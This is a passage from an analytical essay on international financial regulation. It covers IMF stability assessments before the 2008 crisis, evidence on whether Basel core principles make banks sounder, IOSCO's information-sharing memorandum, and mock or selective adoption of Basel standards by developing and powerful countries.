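The IMF published an update of its assessment of Ireland in August 2006, near the top of a property boom. It mentioned the risks from rising house prices and household debt but considered the financial system's outlook positive overall. In stress tests, which estimate how much capital banks would lose in a bad scenario, the main institutions appeared able to withstand a range of shocks. In September 2008 the Irish government had to guarantee its banks' debts, and it eventually put about €64 billion into them. By the end of 2010 Ireland was borrowing from the IMF and the EU.

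Iceland's case is starker because the banks failed so soon after the assessment. An FSAP update dated August 2008 noted that the banks' reported figures were above the regulatory minimums and that stress tests suggested the system was resilient, although it also warned of growing vulnerabilities. The three largest banks, with combined assets of roughly ten times the country's annual output, collapsed in the second week of October. The IMF published the update in December, after approving a rescue loan.

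The accuracy of the stress tests depended on the figures used in them. Iceland's parliamentary investigation later found that the three banks had financed purchases of their own shares, and that this "weak equity" made up more than a quarter of their capital. A bank that lends someone the money to buy its shares, with only the shares as security, gains nothing that can absorb a loss. Suppose a bank reports capital of 12 against risk-weighted assets of 100, and a stress test predicts losses of 3. The bank appears to end with 9, above the 8% minimum. If 3 of the original 12 was weak equity, it actually ends with 6 and fails. The investigation also found that the banks' main owners had borrowed very large sums from them, which the principle on related parties is meant to prevent.

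The United States had no FSAP before the crisis began there, because participation was voluntary and the American government had not signed up. The IMF finished its first assessment of the country in 2010, two years after Lehman Brothers failed. Nobody can know whether an earlier one would have helped, but the Irish and Icelandic reports give reason to doubt it. The assessors would have had to tell the IMF's largest shareholder that its most admired banks were fragile, at a time when few people at the IMF believed it.

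The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from the organisation's management, examined this problem in a 2011 report on the run-up to the crisis. It blamed groupthink and what it called intellectual capture, meaning that staff were too impressed by the authorities and experts of large rich countries to challenge them. Most staff thought a major crisis in such countries was unlikely. Departments did not share what they knew, so concerns about banks often did not reach those advising on the wider economy. Staff also saw little reward for contradicting the prevailing view. The office had also warned in 2006 that voluntary participation left out some countries that mattered to the whole system.

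### Reforms since the crisis

The IMF and the World Bank had begun to change the programme before the 2011 report appeared. From September 2009 they organised assessments around risks, oversight and arrangements for handling a crisis. They also made the IMF responsible for judgements about stability and the World Bank for those about development. The mandatory assessments followed in 2010. Later reviews added countries and extended the subjects to cyber risks and lenders other than banks.

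Making the assessments mandatory brought in the United States, which has taken part three times. It did less to prevent misplaced confidence, because an assessor who is too impressed by a country's central bank will be no more sceptical on a mandatory visit. A five-year cycle also leaves time for a bank to deteriorate between assessments. Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, nearly four years after the IMF's previous assessment of Switzerland, which was on the mandatory list.

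The 2021 review, which produced the current list of 47, is the latest the IMF is known to have completed. Its staff worked on another during 2025, meant to keep the programme effective as finance changes. In the *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2027 Work Program* (2026), the IMF expected its Board to conclude that review between May 2026 and April 2027. The IMF's description of the FSAP, updated in July 2026, still gave the five-year and ten-year cycles.

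### Whether better grades go with sounder banks

If the core principles describe good supervision and the grades measure it well, banks in countries with better grades should be safer. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, tested this with data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's safety by its Z-score:

Z-score = (return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

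The standard deviation measures how much the bank's returns vary. A bank with an average return on assets of 1%, capital equal to 8% of assets and a standard deviation of 1.5% has a Z-score of 6. Its return would have to fall six standard deviations below the average to wipe out its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank.

Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust link between a country's overall compliance with the core principles and its banks' Z-scores. They found no robust link for particular groups of principles either, and no relationship when they used a Z-score for the whole banking system. In the World Bank's version of the paper, they concluded that the results cast doubt on the principles' usefulness in keeping banks sound.

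The grades may be too coarse and too old for such a test. Four grades cannot capture much of the difference between supervisors, and an average hides which principles a country fails. A country that fails only the principle on bad loans can score almost as well as one with no failures, though its banks may be far more dangerous. Assessments also happen years apart, so a researcher may have to compare this year's banks with a judgement of their supervisors made years earlier.

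This reply defends the principles but weakens the case for relying on the grades. If the grades are too imprecise to reveal a pattern among 3,000 banks, an investor or a host supervisor should not use them to judge one country's banks.

A stronger objection is that the Z-score depends on what banks report. In the example, a lenient supervisor might let the bank spread its losses over several years. The standard deviation of its reported returns could then fall from 1.5% to 1%, which would raise its Z-score from 6 to 9 without making the bank any safer. Weak supervision can therefore make banks look sounder, which would hide a real benefit of strong supervision.

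The grades look somewhat better by other measures. Richard Podpiera, in *Does Compliance with Basel Core Principles Bring Any Measurable Benefits?* (2006), compared 65 countries and found that those that complied better had fewer bad loans and lower interest margins, after allowing for differences in economic development. Weak supervisors let banks understate their bad loans, so the true difference may be larger. But countries that comply well may also have better courts and more honest officials, which would reduce bad loans under almost any supervisor.

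*Banking on the Principles* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008) compared countries' compliance with the principles to the financial strength ratings that the credit rating agency Moody's gave their banks. Banks had better ratings in countries that complied better with the principles on information, even after controlling for the quality of a country's institutions. Compliance with the other principles had no robust effect. As Demirgüç-Kunt explains in a World Bank blog post, the information principle requires banks to keep records that give the supervisor a true picture of their condition, and to publish financial statements that do the same for everyone else.

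The study advised countries to consider improving information before other parts of supervision. This is sensible given Iceland's experience, where capital rules and stress tests both relied on misleading figures. But the evidence for it is modest, because Moody's may simply prefer banks whose accounts it can read, and the 2011 study found no robust effect for any group of principles, including those on information.

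## Conditions of membership among securities regulators

The IMF and the World Bank grade countries' securities regulation against principles that IOSCO wrote. IOSCO's *Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation* (2017) sets out 38 of them, most only a sentence long and none as definite as the 8% capital ratio. Under these principles, a securities regulator should be operationally independent and accountable, with adequate resources and the power to inspect firms, investigate them and enforce the law. Other principles describe the rules it should apply, for example that companies should publish accurate results on time and that exchanges should need authorisation to operate.

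Under one IOSCO principle, capital requirements for brokers and similar firms should reflect the risks they take. The principle gives no percentage, so a government can accept it without making any firm raise money. IOSCO's principles gave governments much less to argue about than the Group of Ten had. The Group argued about capital for years, partly because each government could tell from a percentage what its own banks would have to pay.

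Zaring called such standards "unobjectionable" and easy to adopt, at least for regulators that were already sophisticated. IOSCO's members compare their practices at meetings and recommend the most attractive ones to regulators elsewhere, so the principles spread more by example than by pressure. Rich countries devised most of these practices, and Zaring quotes another legal scholar, Jonathan Macey, who considered the process nakedly imperialistic.

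The principles are so broad that accepting them proves little. A regulator may sincerely agree with all 38 but lack the courts and accountants to apply them. The Bank for International Settlements' *IOSCO Principles* (2023) treats effective legal, accounting and auditing systems as preconditions.

Under three of the principles, regulators should be able to share information and help their foreign counterparts. In May 2002 IOSCO defined this much more precisely in a memorandum that lists the records a regulator must be able to obtain and hand over.

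### What a signatory must hand over

Under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), a regulator investigating a possible offence can ask any other signatory for help. Each signatory must be able to obtain records detailed enough to reconstruct the suspicious trades, including transfers into and out of the related bank and brokerage accounts. The records must show who owned or controlled the account, who handled each trade, and the trade's size, time and price. Each signatory must also be able to identify the real owners of companies registered in its territory and take statements from people who know about the matter.

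A signatory may not refuse a request for help on the grounds that the conduct would be legal in its own country. It may refuse if helping would break its own law, if prosecutors in its country have already charged the same people over the same facts, or on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest". It must give its reasons and discuss them with the other regulator. The memorandum does not define the national interest, which gives a government some room to protect someone. The memorandum is not legally binding, and a signatory can leave on 30 days' notice.

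A single agreement also requires far less negotiation. Regulators previously relied on agreements between pairs of countries, and linking 131 regulators this way would take 8,515 agreements (131 × 130 ÷ 2), each with its own terms.

### What each side gains from an insider-trading case

Suppose a director of a company listed in country A learns that another firm is about to make a takeover bid for it. The company's shares trade at 10, and a small company in country B buys 200,000 of them through a local broker. The bid pushes the price to 14, and the small company sells for a profit of 800,000. The regulator in A can see that the orders came from a broker in B, but not who was behind them.

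The investigating regulator asks the regulator in B for help. The broker's records show that the account belongs to the small company, and the ownership records show that the company belongs to the director's brother-in-law. The bank records show that the 2 million used to buy the shares came from the director. If B could supply only the broker's records, the investigation would stop at the name of an unknown company. The memorandum therefore requires bank, brokerage and ownership records together.

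Country A can now prosecute. Country B has spent staff time on an offence that did no harm to its own market, and its main reward is that A will help it in future. Suppose answering a request takes one unit of effort and gives the requesting regulator a benefit worth five. If two large markets send each other ten requests a year, each gains 50 units and spends 10, so reciprocity gives them a good reason to sign. It gives no reason to an offshore centre that makes two requests and receives 100, because the centre gains 10 units, spends 100, and may also lose customers who came for the secrecy.

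In 2010–11, six foreign regulators helped Australia investigate offshore trading by a former fund manager at Macquarie Bank, which had made a profit of about A$1.41 million. The Australian regulator obtained restraining orders and a criminal conviction in less than seven months, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU Ten Years of Enhancing Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation* (2012).

A regulator that helps another sometimes benefits immediately. In 2012 Italy's regulator penalised the head of a Brazilian investment bank for insider trading, and Brazil's regulator formally notified him. The bank was about to sell shares to the public in Brazil. The Brazilian regulator used information from Italy to make the bank update its prospectus, and gave small investors five days to withdraw.

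### Screening an applicant's laws

To join, a regulator answers nine questions about its legal powers and attaches the laws that support each answer. One of seven verification teams, staffed by officials from other regulators, checks the answers and shows the applicant a draft report. A larger screening group then makes a recommendation, and the chairs of three IOSCO bodies decide. A rejected applicant can ask IOSCO's Board to review the decision.

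IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for applicants, shows how detailed the application questions are. A regulator must explain how it would get records from someone it does not regulate, such as a broker who never registered, and what it could do if that person refused. It must also explain how people can own companies in its country, including through bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate. The normal period for keeping records is five years. If only another public body can obtain the information, the applicant usually needs a written commitment from that body.

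Many applicants could not pass without new legislation. The obvious obstacle is a bank secrecy law that prevents the regulator from seeing an account or sending the details abroad. A regulator also falls short if it can help only when someone has broken its own country's law, or if that law stops foreign prosecutors from using the evidence in a criminal trial. According to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct*, 67 jurisdictions had signed in June 2010 and another 43 had been screened but still had legal obstacles to remove, so almost two in five of those screened had fallen short.

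Securities regulators cannot usually change these laws themselves. Screening identifies the provisions that keep them from qualifying, and IOSCO's guide suggests that they use the findings to seek amendments. Many probably welcomed having a reason to ask, since the amendments give them more power at home.

Like the Basel Committee's reviews, the screening covers the law but not how officials use it, so a regulator with every power on the list can still take a year to answer a request.

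### From an invitation to a condition

For the first three years, IOSCO merely encouraged its members to sign. Only eight did so in the first year, according to IOSCO (2022). In April 2005, IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents Committee on the International Benchmark* gave existing members until 1 January 2010 to sign or to commit formally to seeking the legal powers they lacked. It also required applicants for full membership to sign before joining.

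Members that had made the commitment but could not yet sign went on a separate list, Appendix B. This allowed a regulator to show willingness while its legislature considered the matter, but it also let a government that disliked the idea delay without openly refusing. In 2010 IOSCO therefore asked every member on the list to apply for full signatory status by 1 January 2013 and offered technical help. In February 2013 it published the names of all members that had not signed.

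IOSCO (2013) then set out a timetable of penalties for the remaining 28 non-signatories. From September 2013 they could no longer nominate anyone for a leadership post. Those already in such posts were to step down from the end of March 2014. Non-signatories would lose their places on policy committees in June and their votes in September. IOSCO (2014) extended the suspension to all of the Board's other committees and task forces.

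Losing voting rights matters little in an organisation whose standards bind nobody, but another measure in the 2013 resolution could do non-signatories more harm. IOSCO asked its members to consider taking precautions when they authorise or supervise firms linked to non-signatories, because those countries could offer less help in an investigation. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) already had such measures for overseas companies seeking a listing, Investment Executive reported. A company that cannot easily list its shares abroad has a reason to lobby its own government, so the membership rules put pressure on governments partly through companies' access to foreign markets.

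| Date | Signatories | What IOSCO was doing about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | Encouraging them to sign |
| April 2005 | 27 | Setting the 2010 deadline |
| June 2010 | 67 | Setting the 2013 deadline |
| May 2012 | 86 | Announcing a public list |
| 2013 | 97 | Announcing the loss of posts and votes |
| 2014 | 103 | Extending the suspensions |
| October 2022 | 129 | Requiring a signature for full membership |
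| February 2026 | 131 | Continuing to offer help |

The deadlines did not obviously speed up signing. About nine regulators a year signed before IOSCO set any deadline, about eight a year between 2005 and 2010, and nine or ten a year from then until 2013. But the first to sign presumably needed the fewest changes to their laws, so the similar pace among later signatories suggests that IOSCO's pressure helped. Some of the increase also came from new members, who had to sign to join.

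At the end of 2024, the memorandum had 130 signatories out of 157 eligible members, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report*. Seven full members had not signed, six of which were on Appendix B. Full membership now requires a signature, but IOSCO has evidently let some older members stay without one. IOSCO counted 131 signatories in February 2026, and in May the signatories welcomed Belize as the latest to join, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

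### The Financial Stability Board's commitments and its list

The FSB also requires its members to commit to implementing standards, undergoing peer review, and letting the IMF and the World Bank assess their financial systems. The largest economies were meant to set an example before putting pressure on others. The FSB has not backed these commitments with anything like IOSCO's timetable for taking away members' posts and votes. In 2025 it was reviewing how it monitors members' implementation, and the FSB's *Promoting global financial stability* (2026) includes interim findings.

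In March 2010, at the G20's request, the FSB began checking about 60 jurisdictions, including countries outside its membership, against the standards on cooperation and information exchange in banking, insurance and securities. For securities, it considered whether the regulator had signed IOSCO's memorandum. A government that wanted a good result therefore had another reason to change its secrecy laws, and some of the signatures after 2010 may owe as much to the FSB as to IOSCO.

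The FSB first held talks with jurisdictions that had weak records, and publicly named only those that would not cooperate. In November 2011 it named two, Libya and Venezuela, neither of which was an important financial centre. The list alone does not show whether the threat of being named had already persuaded the offshore centres, or whether the test was easy to pass once a government agreed to talk.

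### Requests, answers and convictions

Regulators certainly use the memorandum. They exchanged information under it 56 times in 2003, 5,532 times in 2021 and 6,359 times in 2024.

Much of this growth reflects the larger number of signatories. The 67 regulators of June 2010 formed 2,211 pairs, and signatories made a little over 1,600 requests that year. The 130 regulators of 2024 formed 8,385 pairs. In both years there were roughly three requests for every four pairs. Later signatories tend to have smaller markets, which might have lowered this ratio. Since it did not fall much, the older signatories are probably using the memorandum more than before.

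IOSCO's totals do not show how many requests received a useful answer, because it described the 2021 figure both as requests and as exchanges of information. They also do not show how long replies took. If a signatory stops cooperating, the others can recommend a peer review, a public notice, suspension or removal from the memorandum. In October 2024 IOSCO introduced a handbook with time limits for handling such cases, which suggests that some signatories had not been meeting their obligations.

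The evidence on enforcement consists mostly of individual successes. American regulators announced that $230 million had been returned from overseas accounts in an alleged investment fraud, after help from the Dutch and Swiss authorities. Mark Steward, then head of enforcement at Hong Kong's SFC, said in 2012 that regulators could now investigate cross-border cases that had been impossible ten years earlier. These examples come from an anniversary announcement by IOSCO, which had no reason to mention failed requests. They show that the memorandum can lead to convictions and recovered money, but not how often it does. A better test would compare the results of cross-border investigations before and after countries signed.

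Many countries that sold secrecy signed IOSCO's memorandum even though it was against their interests, and Simmons had expected little harmonisation even in this area. A sceptic could still say that the memorandum is a poor guide to how governments would treat a rule that put their own firms at a disadvantage, because sharing records is an easy subject. It does not require any bank to raise capital, and most regulators expect to need help themselves one day. Cheating is also easier to detect than it is with a capital rule, because a regulator that asks for bank records knows whether it received them.

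Regulators have been slower to sign IOSCO's more demanding memorandum of 2016 than the original, which gives the sceptic some support. The enhanced memorandum covers auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, and it lets regulators compel people to attend interviews, according to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*. IOSCO began taking applications in April 2017 and wants every signatory of the original to move to the new version eventually. By May 2025 the enhanced memorandum had 30 signatories, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The original had 67 signatories after the same length of time, eight years.

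Applications came in more slowly than IOSCO had expected, so it set up a working group to find out why. The extra powers are more intrusive, and regulators that already exchange bank and ownership records gain less from a second agreement. IOSCO has also put much less pressure on its members this time, because they can meet the membership requirement by signing either version. A regulator that stays with the original keeps its vote and committee seats.

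## Adoption on paper and selective adoption

Outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has signed IOSCO's memorandum, but not whether a country follows a capital rule in practice. A country that copies the Basel text into law but lets its banks ignore it can tell investors that it follows Basel, and so can a country that openly adopts half the text and enforces that half strictly.

### What counts as mock compliance

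In mock compliance, a country's rules match the international standard, but supervisors enforce them weakly or banks don't follow them. Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, counts Angola as a case. Angola's banks often lent without collateral, and political favour helped decide who got credit and bank licences. After a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and a fall in oil prices from 2014, the banks risked losing their links to foreign markets. The authorities responded by adopting rules in line with the Basel standards, but mostly did not enforce them.

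Selective adoption is more open than adoption on paper. By January 2019 Kenya had adopted seven of the 18 components of Basel II and III, choosing the simpler ways of measuring risk, and anyone who reads its rules can see what is missing. Countries can also adopt standards late without pretending to comply in the meantime. Ghana had adopted none of the 18 components in 2015 and eight by January 2019, so its rules differed from the newer standards for years.

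A country can also differ from its neighbours while fully complying with the standard. Basel II, for example, allows regulators to forbid banks from using internal models.

### East Asia after the 1997 crisis

As Chey complained, most research on compliance examines only formal compliance. The political economist Andrew Walter (2008) tried to look further in *Governing finance*. After the Asian crisis, most governments in the region promised to adopt international standards, and Walter studied four that came under intense pressure to do so. He examined banking supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, both subjects in Malaysia, and both along with financial disclosure in South Korea. He found mock compliance in varying degrees. Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, likewise judged that companies and officials in the region generally feigned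 compliance with international rules on corporate governance.

*When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter, 2004) explains why some governments adopt a standard without enforcing it. The choice depends on how much real compliance would cost banks and companies, and on how hard it is for outsiders to see whether they comply. Suppose, on a common scale, that real compliance would cost a government's banks 6. The government loses 4 in investor confidence if it openly rejects the standard, and 5 if it adopts the standard without enforcing it and outsiders find out. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss from pretending is 1, so the government pretends. With a 90% chance, the expected loss is 4.5, so it openly refuses. If real compliance cost only 0.5, the government would comply in both cases.

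A financial crisis makes adoption only on paper more likely, because foreign investors and the IMF press harder for reform just when strict rules would expose the largest losses.

Walter compared two standards to test the idea. The IMF's data standard requires governments to publish economic statistics, which costs companies almost nothing, and the IMF announces which countries meet it. International accounting standards can be expensive for companies, and even experts struggle to tell how closely national practice follows them. By the end of 2003, eight of ten major East Asian economies met the data standard, but none had fully adopted the accounting standards.

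This comparison supports only part of the theory. It suggests that governments avoid costly standards, but not that they pretend to comply with them, because a government that has not adopted an accounting standard is not claiming to follow it. Walter also gives no example of a costly standard where compliance is easy to observe, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of cost from the effect of compliance being hard to observe.

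Bank capital is a better test because 90% of countries in a World Bank survey said they had adopted the 8% minimum capital ratio. Walter compared banks' reported capital ratios with Moody's ratings of their financial strength, which run from A (strongest) to E and exclude any help a government might give.

| | Average reported capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's rating, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
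| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| Japan | 10.5% | D- |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |

Indonesian banks reported far more capital than American banks but got the worst rating in the table. A weak rating does not prove that a bank broke the capital rule, since Moody's also considers other factors, so Walter looked at how banks arrived at their ratios. Thai Danu Bank belonged to a Singaporean group, which had to restate the bank's accounts under Singapore's rules for classifying loans. Under those rules, its bad loans were about five times higher. The bank had positive net assets under Thai accounting but was insolvent under Singapore's.

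In Japan, deferred tax assets made up more than half of the major banks' core capital. These are mostly past losses that a bank hopes to use to reduce future tax bills, so they are worth nothing unless the bank makes profits again. American rules let banks count far fewer of them as capital.

Thailand and Japan had published these rules, and the 1988 Accord gave little guidance on when a loan counts as bad. A lawyer could therefore argue that their banks complied with both the Accord and national law. Walter judged compliance by whether the capital could absorb losses. That test is more useful to a depositor, but it is easier to dispute and makes mock compliance harder to distinguish from national discretion.

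Singapore and Hong Kong set minimum capital ratios of 12%, above Basel's 8%. Walter attributes this to the crisis having hurt their banks less, rather than to wealth or independent regulators, since Japan was rich but still lax and Singapore's regulator was not independent. Chey gives more weight to the regulator's independence.

It is also hard to tell who is responsible when enforcement fails. Jones uses "mock compliance" only for deliberate laxity, and treats supervisors who try to enforce a rule but lack the staff as a separate problem. But a government that has promised reforms to the IMF would rather say it lacks the capacity to enforce them than admit it changed its mind. Walter points out that the government may even have underfunded the supervisor on purpose.

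Lax enforcement can sometimes be the least bad choice. Applying the American limit on deferred tax assets would probably have forced Japan to recapitalise, nationalise or close most of its important banks. But leniency also causes problems. Korea let its banks expand quickly into credit cards to rebuild their profits, and within a few years they had many new bad loans.

### How much countries outside the Committee adopted

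The broadest evidence on countries outside the Basel Committee comes from *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, by the Oxford researchers Jones and Zeitz (2017). They divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, then used surveys by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, to count how many each of 100 jurisdictions had adopted by 2015.

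Seventy-one jurisdictions had adopted at least one component of Basel II, and 41 had adopted at least one component of Basel III. On average, a jurisdiction had adopted 3.52 of the ten Basel II components and 1.34 of the eight Basel III components. Jones and Zeitz call this adoption shallow and highly selective.

That description is too harsh for Basel II. Eight of the ten components are alternative ways to measure risk, with three for credit risk, three for operational risk (losses from failures such as fraud or broken computer systems) and two for market risk. The other two are supervisory review and public disclosure. A country that adopts one method for each type of risk, plus supervisory review and disclosure, has a complete version of Basel II with only five components. The 71 adopters averaged almost exactly five, but some had many more, and only 39 had taken something from all three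 parts of the standard (capital requirements, supervisory review and disclosure).

Most countries did not allow the internal models for any kind of risk. Only 19 did, and that number had not grown since 2010, perhaps because the financial crisis had discredited the models.

Basel III has fewer alternatives, so the count is a better guide to what countries left out.

| Basel III component | Jurisdictions that had adopted it, out of 100 |
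|---|---|
| Stricter definition of capital | 34 |
| Capital conservation buffer (an extra layer for all banks) | 24 |
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | 21 |
| Countercyclical buffer (extra capital during credit booms) | 16 |
| Extra requirements for banks important to the domestic system | 15 |
| Leverage ratio | 13 |
| Capital against the risk that trading partners default | 10 |
| Extra capital for globally important banks | 1 |

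The last row is weak evidence of reluctance, because almost no country outside the Committee is home to a globally important bank. Some of the other figures are low because the standards are hard to apply. To set a countercyclical buffer, for example, a supervisor has to recognise a credit bubble while it is growing. The leverage ratio is simple but still came near the bottom, probably because it was so new.

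Regulators answered the survey voluntarily, and nobody verified their replies. Those that had adopted more may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower. The survey also covers only adoption, so a country with mock compliance counts the same as one that enforces every rule.

Jones and Zeitz then looked at which characteristics were associated with wider adoption. Countries with more bank lending relative to the size of their economy had adopted more. Countries with at least one home bank operating abroad had adopted about 1.15 more components of Basel II in 2008 and 0.76 more of Basel III in 2015. Adoption was not related to how much capital banks already held, which suggests that the cost of raising capital was not the main obstacle. It was also not related to the number of supervisors per bank. This does not fit well with the view that scarce staff hold countries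 back, but the staffing data were poor. These are simple comparisons on a small sample, and they cannot establish causes.

### Why regulators with small banks adopt

The project behind Jones's book examined ten countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share banking rules. The researchers interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other specialists. In the table, "ambitious" means a jurisdiction adopted at least one of the more complex components.

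| | Who had most influence on the outcome | Components adopted by January 2019, out of 18 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Politicians, later also regulators and banks | 14 | Ambitious adoption |
| Rwanda | Politicians | 10 | Ambitious adoption |
| West African union | Central bank, under IMF influence | 10 | Ambitious adoption |
| Ghana | Politicians | 8 | Ambitious adoption |
| Tanzania | Regulator | 8 | Selective adoption |
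| Kenya | Regulator | 7 | Selective adoption |
| Bolivia | Regulator | 5 | Selective adoption |
| Nigeria | Regulator | 6 | Mock compliance |
| Angola | Politicians | 5 | Mock compliance |
| Vietnam | Politicians | 3 | Mock compliance |
| Ethiopia | Politicians, who opposed adoption | 0 | No adoption |

Politicians often adopted the standards to impress foreign investors. Rwanda's leaders hoped to turn Kigali into a financial centre. In Ghana, adoption advanced under the New Patriotic Party, which wanted to make the country West Africa's financial hub, and stalled under its main rival. Three days after international sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016, the governor of its central bank promised to adopt the latest standards.

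Banks that want to expand abroad also favour adoption, because it reassures supervisors in the host countries. Pakistan's banks championed Basel III once they had branches in other countries. But few banks from poor countries operate abroad, and the banking industry usually has less political power in these countries than in rich ones.

Regulators also adopt standards because their foreign colleagues have. They meet at conferences and training courses where people discuss regulation in Basel terms, and a regulator who followed international practice is harder to blame if a bank fails. Common rules also make it easier for home and host supervisors to oversee a bank together. Bolivia's regulators wrote much of Basel II into a 2013 law even though the left-wing government wanted to direct credit itself. The politicians then added their own interventions to the law.

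Jones's team found no evidence in any of the eleven cases that foreign banks pushed for adoption. The team had expected them to, because complex rules would burden their smaller local competitors. Foreign banks usually adapted to the local market, which was often profitable and not very competitive, and some warned regulators against the more complex parts of Basel III. Tanzania is a partial exception, since pressure from parent companies helped make banks there more interested in adoption. Jones and Zeitz also found no significant link between foreign banks' share of a market and adoption, although their conclusion lists foreign banks as a plausible influence.

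The IMF encouraged some jurisdictions to adopt the Basel standards and discouraged others. It strongly supported the core principles for banking supervision and paid for training that promoted Basel II and III in Africa. It also strongly encouraged the West African union to adopt Basel II and III, and together with the World Bank it led Pakistan to adopt Basel I. But Belize said that it had not adopted Basel II because the IMF advised against it. Joint IMF and World Bank teams also discouraged Rwanda, Barbados and Cameroon from adopting Basel II, though Rwanda adopted it anyway.

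### Nigeria and the West African union

Florence Dafe, in the chapter on Nigeria, found that the country's regulators promoted Basel II but moved slowly to enforce it. Nigeria's large international banks welcomed the rules as a way to show that they were sound. Its regulators belonged to international networks and believed the rules would help them manage risk. By the usual account of market pressure, Nigeria should therefore have complied well. The regulators moved slowly because some domestic banks were fragile, and strict enforcement might have forced them to intervene in those banks. Politicians would have resisted closing the banks, which employed many people and lent to local companies, and closures could have damaged confidence in other banks.

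The West African union had much weaker reasons to adopt. Its financial sector was small and poorly connected to international markets, although Ecobank, which operates in 36 countries, is based in Togo, a member. Yet the union moved from Basel I to Basel II and III in 2016, began applying the new rules in 2018, and soon had more components of them in place than Nigeria. Its central bank works closely with the IMF and serves all eight member countries, so no single government can easily block it.

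The same independence may cause trouble later. National governments and most local banks had little part in the decision, which has complicated enforcement. Jones and Zeitz cite a 2009 finding that the union's banking commission lacked the power to make banks correct violations. The case study ended about a year after the rules took effect, too early to show whether banks obeyed them. Nigeria's compliance may look worse than the union's partly because researchers had longer to observe it.

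### Whether complex rules help poorer countries

Basel I was 30 pages long. The Basel III standards run to more than 1,800, and the Committee wrote them mainly for large international banks. Critics of using them in poor countries worry that a supervisor with few trained staff may assign them to complicated calculations while banks hide bad loans or lend to their owners. They seldom object that the standards demand too much capital, and more than a third of African regulators already require more than Basel does.

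Some of the complexity also achieves little in countries where few companies have credit ratings. Under Basel II's standard method, a loan to a company with a top rating has a risk weight of 20%, so a bank needs 1.6 of capital for a loan of 100. A loan to an unrated company keeps the 100% weight it had under Basel I, so the bank needs 8. Where hardly any company has a rating, banks and supervisors do extra work for almost the same capital requirement. Where a few large companies do have ratings, banks have a new reason to lend to them rather than to small businesses.

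On the other side, poor countries need sound banks as much as rich ones do, and a ready-made standard saves them the expense of designing their own. Adoption can also strengthen officials who want reform. In Vietnam, reformers in the ruling party used international rules between 1999 and 2006 to discipline state-owned banks. The Oxford studies explain why countries adopt the rules but do not measure whether adoption led to fewer bank failures or less lending to small firms, so neither side has much direct evidence on either effect. The stronger case seems to be that most poor countries should adopt the core principles and the simpler capital rules but not internal models.

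The usual answer is proportionality, which means applying simpler rules to smaller and simpler banks. Several of the Committee's members do this. Brazil applies the full Basel III framework only to its six largest internationally active banks, and Hong Kong lets small banks with simple business use a modified version of Basel I for credit risk. Countries outside the Committee can adapt the rules too. The Philippine central bank changed the capital requirements for loans to small and medium-sized businesses to avoid discouraging banks from making them. In 2011 the IMF, the World Bank and the FSB advised countries with few international links or too few supervisors to start with the core principles and adopt the newer capital standards at their own pace.

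Jones considers this advice sensible but incomplete, because it ignores why governments adopt the rules. Investors may see a country that simplifies the rules as a laggard. The rating agency Fitch, for example, marked Colombia's banks down against foreign peers because the country had not fully aligned its rules with Basel III. Adapting the rules also takes skilled staff, and the regulators who have to do it have the fewest.

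Jones therefore wants the Committee to build simpler options into its standards from the start and to give poorer countries more say. Only two of the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries, India and Indonesia, had seats when the book appeared. Simpler options from the Committee would help only if investors and rating agencies accepted them as a real alternative. Basel II already contained a simplified method for credit risk that was meant for developing countries and very similar to Basel I, but many of their governments still wanted the newer rules.

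## When powerful members depart from the standard

Other countries' banks hardly notice when Kenya leaves out half of the Basel standards, but they do notice when the United States or the European Union departs from them, because American and European banks compete in every large market. These two jurisdictions also had the most influence over the standards, so one might expect them to find the standards easiest to follow.

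Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance*, tried to explain why powerful members have had so much room to depart from the standards. The United States was the main promoter of Basel II but did not apply it in practice before the 2008 crisis. The EU helped to negotiate Basel III, then passed the law that earned it a poor compliance grade in 2014.

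### Agreement abroad, resistance at home

Quaglia divides the process into two stages. In the first, regulators negotiate in Basel. They have no formal mandate from their legislatures and the result needs no ratification, so most politicians pay little attention. The US Congress held its first hearing on Basel II in February 2003, more than three and a half years after the negotiations had gathered pace, and its first on Basel III only three months before the Committee issued the texts. Large international banks follow the talks much more closely. The Committee could not design Basel II's internal models by itself, so it relied on these banks for technical help. Associations of small American banks objected, without success, that the draft benefited only the largest banks.

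The second stage begins when a government has to turn the agreement into domestic law and it becomes clear who will pay. Smaller banks have much better access to their own legislators than to the Basel Committee. Together with the companies they lend to, they persuade politicians to delay or change the rule.

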